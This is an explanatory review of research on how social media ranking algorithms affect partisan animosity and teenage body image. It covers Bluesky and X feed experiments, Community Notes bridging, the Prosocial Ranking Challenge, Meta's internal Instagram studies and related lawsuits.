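Participants also rated how each party felt about the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. Brady and colleagues found that, after the election, people with the engagement feed perceived more dislike on both sides than people with the chronological feed, by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points. This fits the original theory better than the results on toxic posts do. However, the diversified feed did not significantly reduce perceived dislike compared with the engagement feed. A referee wondered whether the new feed had changed too little. The team checked whether people whose feeds had lost more IME content became more accurate about how common it was, and found no sign of this. But the feeds that lost a lot and those that lost little differed by only about 2.5 percentage points, so a stronger intervention might still work.

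Participants' own animosity was a secondary outcome. In the first round of review, a referee noted that an earlier experiment with 17,635 people had changed affective polarisation by only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, too little for a study of this size to detect. The team then made perceived animosity a main outcome instead. Another referee objected that beliefs about other people are easier to shift than votes or behaviour, and matter less. The same referee worried that participants might guess what the researchers hoped to find, so the instructions said little about how the feeds differed. Participants' positions on abortion, immigration and four other issues became neither more nor less extreme, but their own animosity may have changed by an amount too small to detect.

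After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed, although they rated the posts themselves as slightly less enjoyable. The three groups logged in about equally often, which the authors take as a sign that a platform can reduce toxic content without losing activity. This is weak evidence, because participants had agreed to log in twice a day and the analysis excluded people who seldom used the feed. Enjoyment is the better measure here, and the results at least give platforms no reason to think users would miss the hostility.

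Dropouts could also have affected the results. Of the 1,834 people who opened their assigned feed, 1,475 completed enough of the study to be included. The dropout rate was 21.8% for the chronological feed and 17.2% for the diversified one, a difference that chance could explain. With the editor's approval, the team had relaxed its rule on how many weeks a participant had to complete. At a referee's request, it repeated the analysis with even looser rules and reached the same conclusions.

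None of the feeds detectably changed how likely people were to like, share, comment on or write IME or toxic posts. However, the authors calculated that for most types of content the data ruled out only falls of more than about 50% to 70% and rises of more than about 100% to 175%. The experiment might therefore have missed a 50% increase in engagement with moralised posts caused by the engagement feed.

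One reason is that only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic posts, and the most active 5% accounted for 75% of that engagement. The invented network of 1,000 members is therefore plausible. A small minority produces most of the signals that an engagement-based ranking learns from, and everyone else sees the result. Much of the toxic content comes from strangers. At its peak, 15.8% of the posts that the feeds took from outside a user's network were toxic, compared with 10.0% of those from accounts inside it.

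### Believing a norm, voicing it and holding it

What people post can differ from what they approve of and from what they think their group approves of. On Bluesky, the engagement feed changed how far people approved of toxic posts and how far they thought others did, but it had no detectable effect on what they posted. The two changes were about the same size. People may have adopted what they took to be the group's standard, or they may have grown tired of the fighting and assumed that everyone else had too. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the team randomly assigned feeds, not beliefs. One referee raised this point about the team's plan to trace animosity back to perceived norms.

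Whether people voice an opinion also depends on how they expect others to react. In an experiment reported in Neuroscience News' *People in the Minority Often Self-Silence, Affecting Their Behavior*, students with a minority view on a food proposal held back in three-minute conversations with someone who expressed the majority view. They held back somewhat even with a stranger who agreed with them. Such fears can be exaggerated. PsyPost's *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* describes research by Trevor Spelman, a co-author of the Bluesky study, and others, and connects the error to pluralistic ignorance, the mistaken belief that one's private views are unusual. This kind of silence makes a feed even less representative, because the people who could correct the impression don't post. It affects both the chronological feed and the diversified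 one, which can make the loudest users less prominent but can't show opinions that nobody has written.

Social psychologists call it compliance when people go along with a group in public without changing their minds, and conversion or private acceptance when they do change their minds. *Believed but Not Said* (2026), a study of discussions among LLMs, summarises classic research on people, which found that majorities mostly produce compliance, as in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. The same research found that minorities influence private judgement more than public behaviour.

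Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, applied this distinction to groups of chatbots. They put 127 people into group chats, each with three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant. In another, one dissented while two took the participant's side. In a third, the dissent spread from one agent to the others until it became the majority view. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to 50 at the start and again before and after each of four rounds of chat.

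People moved their stated opinions towards the majority, even though it consisted of software that could not approve or disapprove of them. A new rating at the end of a chat doesn't by itself show whether someone was persuaded by the arguments or only went along with the group. To find out, researchers would have to ask again later, in a setting where the agents don't seem to be involved. In the chats, agreement among three copies of one model is not evidence of what any group of people thinks, whereas a hostile minority in a Bluesky feed is at least part of the group that readers are trying to judge.

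## Feeds redesigned to reduce hostility

The Bluesky experiment could easily have missed a small change in how participants themselves felt about the other party. Two other field experiments measured those feelings as a main outcome, and both found a small change. Unlike the experiments with chronological feeds, these two kept the platform's ranked feed but moved, replaced or added particular kinds of posts.

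### Re-ranking a feed inside the browser

When someone opens X in a browser, the page loads a batch of posts from X's servers and displays them in the order they arrive. A browser extension, a small program the user installs, can intercept the batch, send it to the researchers' server and give the page a new order to display. The method doesn't need the platform's permission. EurekAlert!, a science news service, compares it to an ad blocker.

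Intercepting and rearranging posts delays the feed by a second or more. The delay alone might make people use the feed less, so the researchers slow the control group's feed by the same amount. A browser extension can rearrange only the posts it has intercepted, usually the first 50 or so, and it works only on desktop, not in the phone apps.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. An LLM checked political posts for eight "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity" factors: partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to bipartisanship, social distrust, social distance and biased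 evaluation of politicised facts. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

For the first three of the ten days, the extension changed nothing. After that, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts, taken from other participants' feeds, that fitted the participant's own politics. Each treatment had its own control group.

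An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that the day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). In short surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported about 5 points less anger and the second about 5 points more, on a scale from 0 to 100. The later survey found no such difference, so the effect on mood probably faded quickly. Neither treatment significantly changed time on X, likes or reposts.

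Hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the intervention. Pushing them down the feed cut exposure by 91% and inserting extra ones raised it by 23%, yet the two treatments changed feelings by about the same amount. Perhaps the inserted posts were more persuasive because they all came from the reader's own side. But both confidence intervals are wide, so the true effects may not be equal. The experiment is better evidence that hostile posts affect feelings than of how much each additional post matters.

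The participants were also likely to respond to such a change. All identified as Democrats or Republicans, and the researchers excluded about a quarter of those they screened because politics made up less than 5% of their feeds.

### Rewarding approval from both sides

A platform can promote content that opposing groups both value, instead of demoting posts that divide people. This is called bridging-based ranking. It has to account for whether the people who approve of a post usually disagree with each other, as well as how many likes the post gets, because thousands of likes can come from one camp.

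X uses bridging in Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the programme's original name, describe a model that predicts how user u will rate note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, iₙ, is the approval that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint explains. The model estimates viewpoints from the pattern of past ratings, without labels for who is on the left or right. In the 2022 version, X showed a note to the public only if iₙ was at least 0.40.

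Suppose that μ is 0.3 and all raters are equally generous, so that iᵤ is 0. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of 1 and right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1. They rate two invented notes:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 18 of 18 | 8 of 10 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Overall share of helpful ratings | 90% | 80% |
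| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's own score, iₙ | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For note A, the model has to predict 1 on the left and 0 on the right, which it can do with 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. For note B, it predicts 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for everyone. The bridging model shows note B and hides note A, whereas the programme's earlier rule, which required 84% helpful ratings, would have done the reverse.

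Now suppose that only left-leaning people rate note A, and all of them find it helpful. After accounting for μ, 0.7 of approval is left to explain, and the ratings can't be used to tell whether it comes from the note's quality or its politics. Training penalises large values, five times more heavily for iₙ than for fₙ, so the model attributes about 0.58 to viewpoint and only about 0.12 to the note itself. More approval from the left alone would never bring the note to 0.40.

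In a survey experiment, notes chosen by the bridging model made Twitter users 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the earlier rule. A later survey put the bridging model's figure at 26%. In live tests, users who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. Wojcik and the other researchers worked at Twitter, but the live tests measured users' actual behaviour rather than their stated intentions.

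But bridging doesn't measure truth, so an accurate note that one side refuses to accept may never appear. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) also criticise the model for giving all raters equal influence on a note's quality score after accounting for ideology. They want a version that needs fewer ratings and is harder to manipulate.

### Agreement and accuracy in a three-post feed

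*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that tested bridging on posts instead of notes. The researchers first asked 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, to upvote, downvote or ignore 72 short posts on six topics. Another 1,000 people stated their beliefs on those topics, read feeds of three posts and stated their beliefs again.

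The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* lists the five ways the researchers chose posts. They picked posts at random, or picked those with the most engagement of any kind, those approved of by the reader's own political side, or those approved of by both sides. In the fifth method, "intelligence-based" ranking, they picked posts they expected to make the group's beliefs more accurate.

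Showing readers posts that their own side approved of led to more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other method, yet readers found these feeds more insightful. A platform that asked these readers which feed was best might therefore have picked the one with the worst effect on their beliefs. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences had a related problem, since it removed many tweets by their opponents.

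Bridging increased agreement on some topics, and intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy on some topics. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), accuracy improved mainly on questions with an objective answer, and neither method was best on every topic. People answered right after reading three posts on a topic, so the experiment can't show whether their new beliefs lasted. The results suggest that agreement and accuracy are separate goals, and that ranking posts to improve one may do little to improve the other.

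### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking algorithms on real social media feeds. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 Americans. A browser extension re-ranked their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, except in a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings. Three of the algorithms came from a competition judged by academics, and the organisers chose the other two. The team defined "prosocial" content as content that was informative, constructive or pro-democracy, or that bridged divides.

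The organisers' two rankers used classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. "Uprank Bridging" moved up posts and comments that showed reasoning, compassion, curiosity, respect or affinity with others, or told a personal story. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did the same and moved down insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar content.

The competition's three rankers changed which posts people saw:

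- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts, mostly with ones that contradict party stereotypes. One example in the instructions to its LLM was Texas producing more solar energy than California.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with others that an LLM expected both parties to value. The LLM gave each post a score from 1 to 5 for the average Democrat and another for the average Republican, and the post needed at least 3 from both. A post with scores of 5 and 2 would fail, while one with two 3s would pass.
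- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, matched to topics the user already saw. These made up at most 15% of the feed.

The table shows differences from the control group. An asterisk marks those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation index (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
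| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

The polarisation index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, narrowly missing statistical significance at the 5% level. People seem to have warmed a little to the other side and cooled a little towards their own. The 2.11 degrees in the earlier experiment referred only to warmth towards the other side, so the two results measure different things, although Stray and colleagues call them similar.

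All five estimates point towards less polarisation, but they are too imprecise to show which ranker works best. Diverse Approval, the ranker most like Community Notes, had the smallest estimated reduction, which is still a little disappointing for bridging. It used an LLM's predictions of what each party would value rather than real ratings, and the team did not systematically check those predictions.

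Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day (about 7%) and time on Reddit by 0.20 (about 11%), while time on X rose by 0.32 (about 11%). Participants averaged only 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X in their desktop browsers. The team doesn't know why X differed, but the result shows that making a feed less divisive doesn't necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

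Users reported slightly worse experiences when asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen content they considered bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts that users hadn't chosen to follow, and reading more news may simply be unpleasant.

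The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence or empathy with the other side. None of them, including Add News, detectably improved people's knowledge of current events. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. With ten primary outcomes, a simple correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.005, but the estimate for the polarisation index implies one of about 0.02. The case for a real effect on polarisation therefore depends partly on the earlier experiment, which found a change in the same direction.

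### Who stayed in the study

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. The team had hoped to retain up to 80%. The extension changed nothing for at least the first two weeks, so most of those who left early can't have been reacting to the new rankings. Later, people in the treatment and control groups completed surveys at almost the same rate. Attrition therefore probably didn't create the effect, but it makes the sample less typical. The team screened more than 250,000 people to find participants who used Chrome on a computer, did at least 30% of their social media use there and would let researchers record their feeds.

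The effect may also depend on X. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X before the rankings changed, the estimate fell from 0.027 to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. But this exclusion removed nearly half of the data, and excluding only people who used X for more than five minutes a week left the estimate at 0.027. It is unclear whether the rankers would help someone who uses only Facebook or Reddit.

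### Does an effect this small matter?

Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so Stray and colleagues equate a reduction of 1.5 degrees with reversing two and a half years of that rise. This comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the average gap fell from about 40 degrees to 39, a change too small to notice in someone you know.

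A small shift in the average can still affect many people. If the gaps follow a bell curve with the study's standard deviation of 35 degrees, about 15.9% of people have a gap above 75. Shifting everyone by 1.5 degrees would reduce that share to about 14.9%, or about a million fewer people on a platform with 100 million users. But most of them would have moved only from just above 75 to just below it. This reduction is impressive only if such a small change in feeling alters what people do, and the experiment found no effect on support for violence. Scholars also disagree about whether affective polarisation leads to violence or weakens democratic norms.

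The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* makes better arguments. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Participants spent less than nine minutes a day on the three sites in their desktop browsers, so the rankers had little opportunity to influence them. Like the Facebook experiments, the experiment couldn't show whether users, politicians and journalists would post less hostile content if a platform re-ranked everyone's feed.

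These are good reasons to think the experiment underestimates what a platform could achieve, but nobody has measured by how much. Writers might also learn to produce posts that score well but are no more constructive, as publishers learned to write clickbait.

Another advantage of a ranker is that it can keep working for as long as the platform runs it. One-off treatments, such as a conversation or a short video, narrow the thermometer gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect tends to wear off. The announcement goes further and calls the ranker's effect permanent and "potentially compounding", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that six months was long enough for users to settle into a stable response. If they had settled, any further gains would have to come from changes in what other people post.

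The effect is probably real, but it is too small to justify much disruption by itself. A platform that could achieve it without losing users would have little reason not to. Objections about what such a ranker would hide are harder to answer.

### Who decides what counts as hostile?

Piccardi and colleagues took their eight factors from earlier research and regard them as threats to democracy that both parties should recognise. But their LLM classified a third of all political posts as hostile, which is a lot for a category meant to capture threats to democracy. Opposing a bipartisan deal or distrusting other people can be reasonable. A post that expresses only one factor doesn't count as hostile, because the threshold is four, but a furious post about a real abuse of power could still reach it.

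Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that "censorship concerns" led the team to demote posts instead of removing them. Readers could still find the demoted posts by scrolling far enough, but they saw 91% fewer of them, so for most readers demotion was not very different from removal.

The risk to legitimate anger is easier to see in the weights of Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic. Each of the six constructive qualities adds up to 1/6 to a post's score. Moral outrage subtracts up to 1/18, and toxicity and insults subtract up to 1/8 each. Suppose a nurse describes how her hospital ignored warnings before a patient died, and calls its managers a disgrace. In this invented case, the classifiers give her post 0.9 for personal story, 0.6 for reasoning, 0.9 for moral outrage and 0.5 each for toxicity and insult:

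(0.9 + 0.6) / 6 − 0.9 / 18 − (0.5 + 0.5) / 8 = 0.075

A polite "thanks for sharing", with 0.8 for respect and 0.2 for affinity, scores 1.0 / 6 = 0.167 and ranks above the nurse's post. Under Uprank Bridging alone, her post would score 0.25 and rank first. Her outrage lowers its score by only 0.05, and most of the penalty comes from the harsh wording. A platform could reduce this problem by penalising threats and attacks on identity but not anger, although nobody has tested whether the feed would still affect polarisation.

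Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. That is sensible, but people who benefit from the current order will usually find it easier to sound constructive than people protesting against it. The Bluesky feed that demoted toxic posts and superposters raises the same concern. Add News reduced polarisation about as much as the ranker that penalised outrage, without demoting particular kinds of posts. It would be the safer choice for a platform worried about silencing people, if users would accept the extra news.

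Platforms have so far adopted bridging mainly for notes. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the company's version, in which a note appears only if people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Stray and colleagues also cite a leaked document showing that Meta once used approval from diverse groups as a signal for ranking comments. Neither Stray and colleagues nor Piccardi and colleagues report that a large platform has adopted one of their rankers for its main feed.

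Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are instead building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or create such feeds. This partly answers the objection about who defines "prosocial", since nobody has to accept the team's definition. But the people who choose a calmer feed may not be those who write or share the most hostile posts, and if few people used it, politicians would have little reason to change how they write.

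## Instagram, appearance and how teenagers see themselves

The main worry about Instagram, Meta's app for sharing photos and short videos, is how it affects the way teenagers, especially girls, feel about themselves. People judge themselves partly by comparing themselves with others, which psychologists call social comparison. A girl who is content with her figure may feel less so after half an hour of looking at other girls' beach photos.

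Meta's own researchers thought Instagram was worse in this respect than its rivals, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) put on record. They reasoned that Instagram focuses on bodies and lifestyles, whereas TikTok is mostly about performance and Snapchat's jokey filters keep attention on the face.

### How a pause could become a feed full of bodies

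Suppose a 15-year-old stops for ten seconds at a photo of a fitness model. The recommender records a long view, whatever her reason for stopping, and predicts that she will stop at similar photos. It adds more of them to her feed and to her Explore page, which recommends posts from accounts she doesn't follow. People choose their best pictures and often edit them, so she comes off worse in most of the comparisons she makes. If feeling worse makes her look longer, the recommender shows her even more of these photos.

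Some evidence suggests that Instagram's recommender plays a part in this. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that Instagram suggested accounts filled with pictures of underweight women to users who seemed keen to become thin. Many of these accounts openly encouraged anorexia or bulimia. Meta's researchers had also warned in March 2020 that the Explore page could send users deep into harmful content. Neither source measured how much worse the recommendations made users feel.

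The ranking is also only one possible cause. Retouched photos might do harm no matter who or what selects them, friends' posts might hurt more than models' posts, and long hours on a phone might do harm by cutting into sleep. Suppose the girl sees 300 posts a day, 30 of them about bodies. A ranking that halved the share of posts about bodies would bring the number down to 15, and so would a time limit that halved her scrolling. But with the time limit, she would also have more time to sleep and see fewer posts from friends. If she then felt better, it would be unclear which change had helped.

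### What Meta asked teenage girls

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published leaked research from Meta, then called Facebook. One slide from 2019 had the headline "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

*Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, Facebook's commentary on the slides, explains the survey behind this figure. Users in six countries answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether they had had particular problems in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Those who reported at least one problem then got more questions about one of them, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact. Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the questions about body image.

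The "one in three" figure refers to girls who already had a problem with their body image. Writing for Meta, Raychoudhury (2021) pointed out in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that 22% of this group said Instagram made them feel better about it and 45.5% said it had no impact. If 40% of all girls had the problem (an invented figure), a third of them would be about 13% of all girls. With 150 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either way, and this sample wasn't random.

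Raychoudhury, who headed Meta's research, added that on the other 11 problems the slide covered, more girls said Instagram made things better than said it made them worse. Among girls who had felt lonely, for instance, 51% said better and 13% said worse. In another survey, 346 American teenagers said Instagram improved how they felt about their lives and 137 said the opposite.

Facebook objects in its commentary that the survey asked people to judge Instagram's effect on themselves with nothing to compare it with. A girl can't know how she would have felt without the app, so she may blame it for something her classmates did, or credit it with a recovery that would have happened anyway. If that makes the "one in three" figure unreliable, the 51% used in Instagram's defence is unreliable too. The contrast between problems is harder to dismiss, because a general habit of blaming or praising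 Instagram would affect all 12 answers and wouldn't explain why body image was the only problem that more girls said the app made worse than better.

Meta later ran a much larger survey, asking 50,590 people in ten countries about appearance in February 2021, according to Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and Teens Summaries from the Facebook Files*. Among teenage girls, 48% said they often or always compared their appearance with others' on Instagram, versus 33% of all respondents. 37% of the girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or looks, compared with 26% of all respondents.

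### What Instagram showed the teenagers who felt worst

Reuters revealed a later internal Meta study in October 2025. According to the Deccan Chronicle's copy of the story, *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. They then sorted by hand a sample of the posts each teenager had seen over three months.

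| Share of what they saw | 223 who often felt bad about their bodies | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| "Eating disorder adjacent" posts | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Provocative posts overall (mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty, suffering) | 27% | 13.6% |

The first category covered prominent display of chest, buttocks or thighs, explicit judgements of body types, and posts about disordered eating or negative body image. None of this broke Instagram's rules. If all the teenagers saw about the same number of posts, the 223 teenagers, 19% of the sample, saw 43% of this material.

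The researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of causation, since unhappy teenagers might have sought out such posts. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram was profiling vulnerable teenagers and showing them more harmful content. She noted that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed, not from search. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed teenagers.

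Both explanations can be true of the same girl. She may look for dieting posts because she is unhappy, and the recommender may then show her far more than she looked for. The threefold difference could arise even if the posts had no effect on mood. The difference does show that the teenagers who felt worst about their bodies saw the most of the content that Meta's own advisers wanted limited. Meta's screening tools were poorly suited to limiting it, because they were built to catch rule-breaking and missed 98.5% of the sensitive content the researchers identified.

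### What experiments have found

Researchers can only tell whether appearance posts lower self-evaluation if they randomly assign who sees them. In *Picture Perfect*, Kleemans, Daalmans and colleagues (2018) did this with 144 girls aged 14 to 18, who saw either original Instagram selfies or versions with retouched faces and reshaped bodies. The girls who saw the altered versions, many of whom hadn't noticed the reshaping, felt worse about their own bodies, especially if they tended to compare themselves with others.

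Telling teenagers that photos have been retouched might not help. Snopes' *Facebook Knew for 1 1/2 years Instagram Is Bad for Teens* (2021) reports that adolescent girls felt worse after seeing retouched photos, even in studies where they knew about the retouching. Labels on AI-generated faces might also fail to help, but this is a guess based on research on photos of real people.

Friends' posts can have a similar effect without any recommender. In *The effects of active social media engagement with peers on body image in young women* (2019), Hogue and Mills had 118 women comment on a photo of either a family member or a peer they found more attractive than themselves. Only those who commented on the peer felt worse about their looks. Beauty filters also let users compare themselves with an edited version of their own face. In *Uploading your best self* (2020), Tiggemann, Anderberg and Brown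 found that young women were in a worse mood and less satisfied with their faces after taking and editing a selfie.

Idealised images can have a fairly large short-term effect on how people see their bodies. *Social media, body image, and the question of causation* (De Valle, Gallego-García and colleagues, 2021) pooled the research and found that seeing such images lowered people's body image by about 0.6 SD in experiments. In studies that followed people over time, the link between social media use and later body image was only about −0.08. The effect of one photo may fade within the hour, or total use may be a poor measure because it counts football clips and messages from family along with photos of fitness models.

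Experiments that reduce people's social media use last longer, but they can't identify what caused any improvement. For *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth With Emotional Distress*, Thai, Davis and colleagues (2023) recruited 220 students aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression. Half had to limit social media use on their phones to an hour a day for three weeks. This group came to feel better about their appearance and weight, while the others did not. The participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported the improvement they expected.

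The biggest experiment of this kind was part of the same project as the 2020 tests of chronological feeds. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave one of the two apps for the six weeks before that year's American election, and compared them with people who left for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. The Instagram effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to roughly the 52nd. The participants were adults, and the index didn't measure how they felt about their bodies.

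None of these experiments isolates the effect of the ranking. To do that, researchers would have to change only how the app selects posts, without changing teenagers' accounts or limiting their time on the app, and then ask how they felt about their bodies. The chronological-feed experiment on Instagram changed the ranking, but it studied adults and was designed to study politics. The ranking is therefore the least tested part of the mechanism, even though it is the part that uses AI.

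### Small averages and vulnerable teenagers

Some researchers doubt that social media affects teenagers much. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments in *Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health* and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero.

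Distress may also lead teenagers to use social media more. Heffer, Good and colleagues (2019), in *The longitudinal association between social-media use and depressive symptoms among adolescents and young adults*, followed 594 Canadian adolescents for two years. Heavier use didn't predict later symptoms of depression, but among girls, symptoms predicted heavier use later.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had grouped one-day breaks, when people may just miss their phones, with breaks of several weeks, which tended to help. A more general objection is that an average can hide the teenagers who are affected. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, questioned 63 teenagers several times a day for a week. After passively scrolling, 46% tended to feel better, 44%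 felt no different and 10% felt worse.

The two camps can disagree about the same average effect because it doesn't show how the effect is spread across users. If Instagram lowered the mood of one user in ten by 0.4 SD and didn't affect the rest, the average effect would be 0.04 SD, almost exactly what Allcott and colleagues found. The average would be the same if every user's mood fell by 0.04 SD, a change that would hardly matter to anyone.

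To tell these apart, researchers have to predict who is vulnerable and then test those people. The work on girls who often compare themselves with others comes closest to this, and it supports the concern about subgroups. Allcott and colleagues also found signs that women under 25 accounted for the Instagram effect, but only in an exploratory analysis. I would not call the average effects reassuring, but the claim that Instagram has damaged a whole generation's body image needs much better evidence than this.

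### What the courts have decided

Young people, school districts and governments have filed thousands of lawsuits against platforms in American courts. Most target the platforms' design, because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. According to The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial*, a November 2025 ruling by the Los Angeles judge Carolyn Kuhl distinguished features for publishing content, which Section 230 might protect, from design choices such as the timing of notifications and the lack of parental controls, which it might not.

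In the first case to reach a jury, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Judge Kuhl refused a new trial in June, noting that the court had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content (Insurance Journal, 2026). She found that the woman was "harmed by the design features of Instagram, regardless of any content" (OpenClassActions, *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict*, 2026). Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

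Other courts have also let design claims go ahead. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 doesn't protect Meta from the state's claims about Instagram's design. In August a federal appeals court rejected Meta's attempt to stop the federal cases before trial. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the judges said Section 230 can be a defence against liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued.

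Design and content are hard to separate when it comes to body image. A photo of a thin model is content and a "like" counter is design, but a recommender that sends a girl a hundred such photos is arguably both. A jury that must ignore content can decide whether autoplay and endless scrolling made her use the app compulsively, but it can't easily decide whether the photos made her dislike her body, which is what most of the experiments are about.

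The next Los Angeles trial might have tested this, since two teenagers blamed the platforms for disordered eating as well as depression, but the companies settled before a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with one teenager days before the trial and with the other on 30 October, after jury selection began. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled on 2 November. TikTok and YouTube had settled earlier.

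The states have won far larger sums. A New Mexico jury awarded $375 million after finding that Meta had hidden how much its apps harmed mental health, and a judge later added $567 million for measures to protect young users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. A $25 billion penalty from the same state in October concerned privacy and hate speech. In August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with nearly every other state. Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion over ten years, but it will pay about $5.3 billion of that only if TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits and make matching payments. A settlement is weak evidence on whether Instagram harmed anyone, because companies also settle to avoid the risk and publicity of a trial.

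### New settings for teenagers

Meta introduced Teen Accounts in 2024, with automatic protections such as private profiles. The August settlement goes further for users under 18 in the participating states, and its terms address each of the suspected causes.

| Suspected cause | Main change |
|---|---|
| Ranking | Teenagers can choose a feed without personal recommendations, and parents can require it |
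| Appearance content | Meta keeps its existing "13+" content settings, which take film ratings as a model |
| Comparison with peers | Instagram and Facebook hide like counts by default |
| Edited faces | Meta blocks filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up |
| Time | A limit of two hours a day across both apps, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both on by default |

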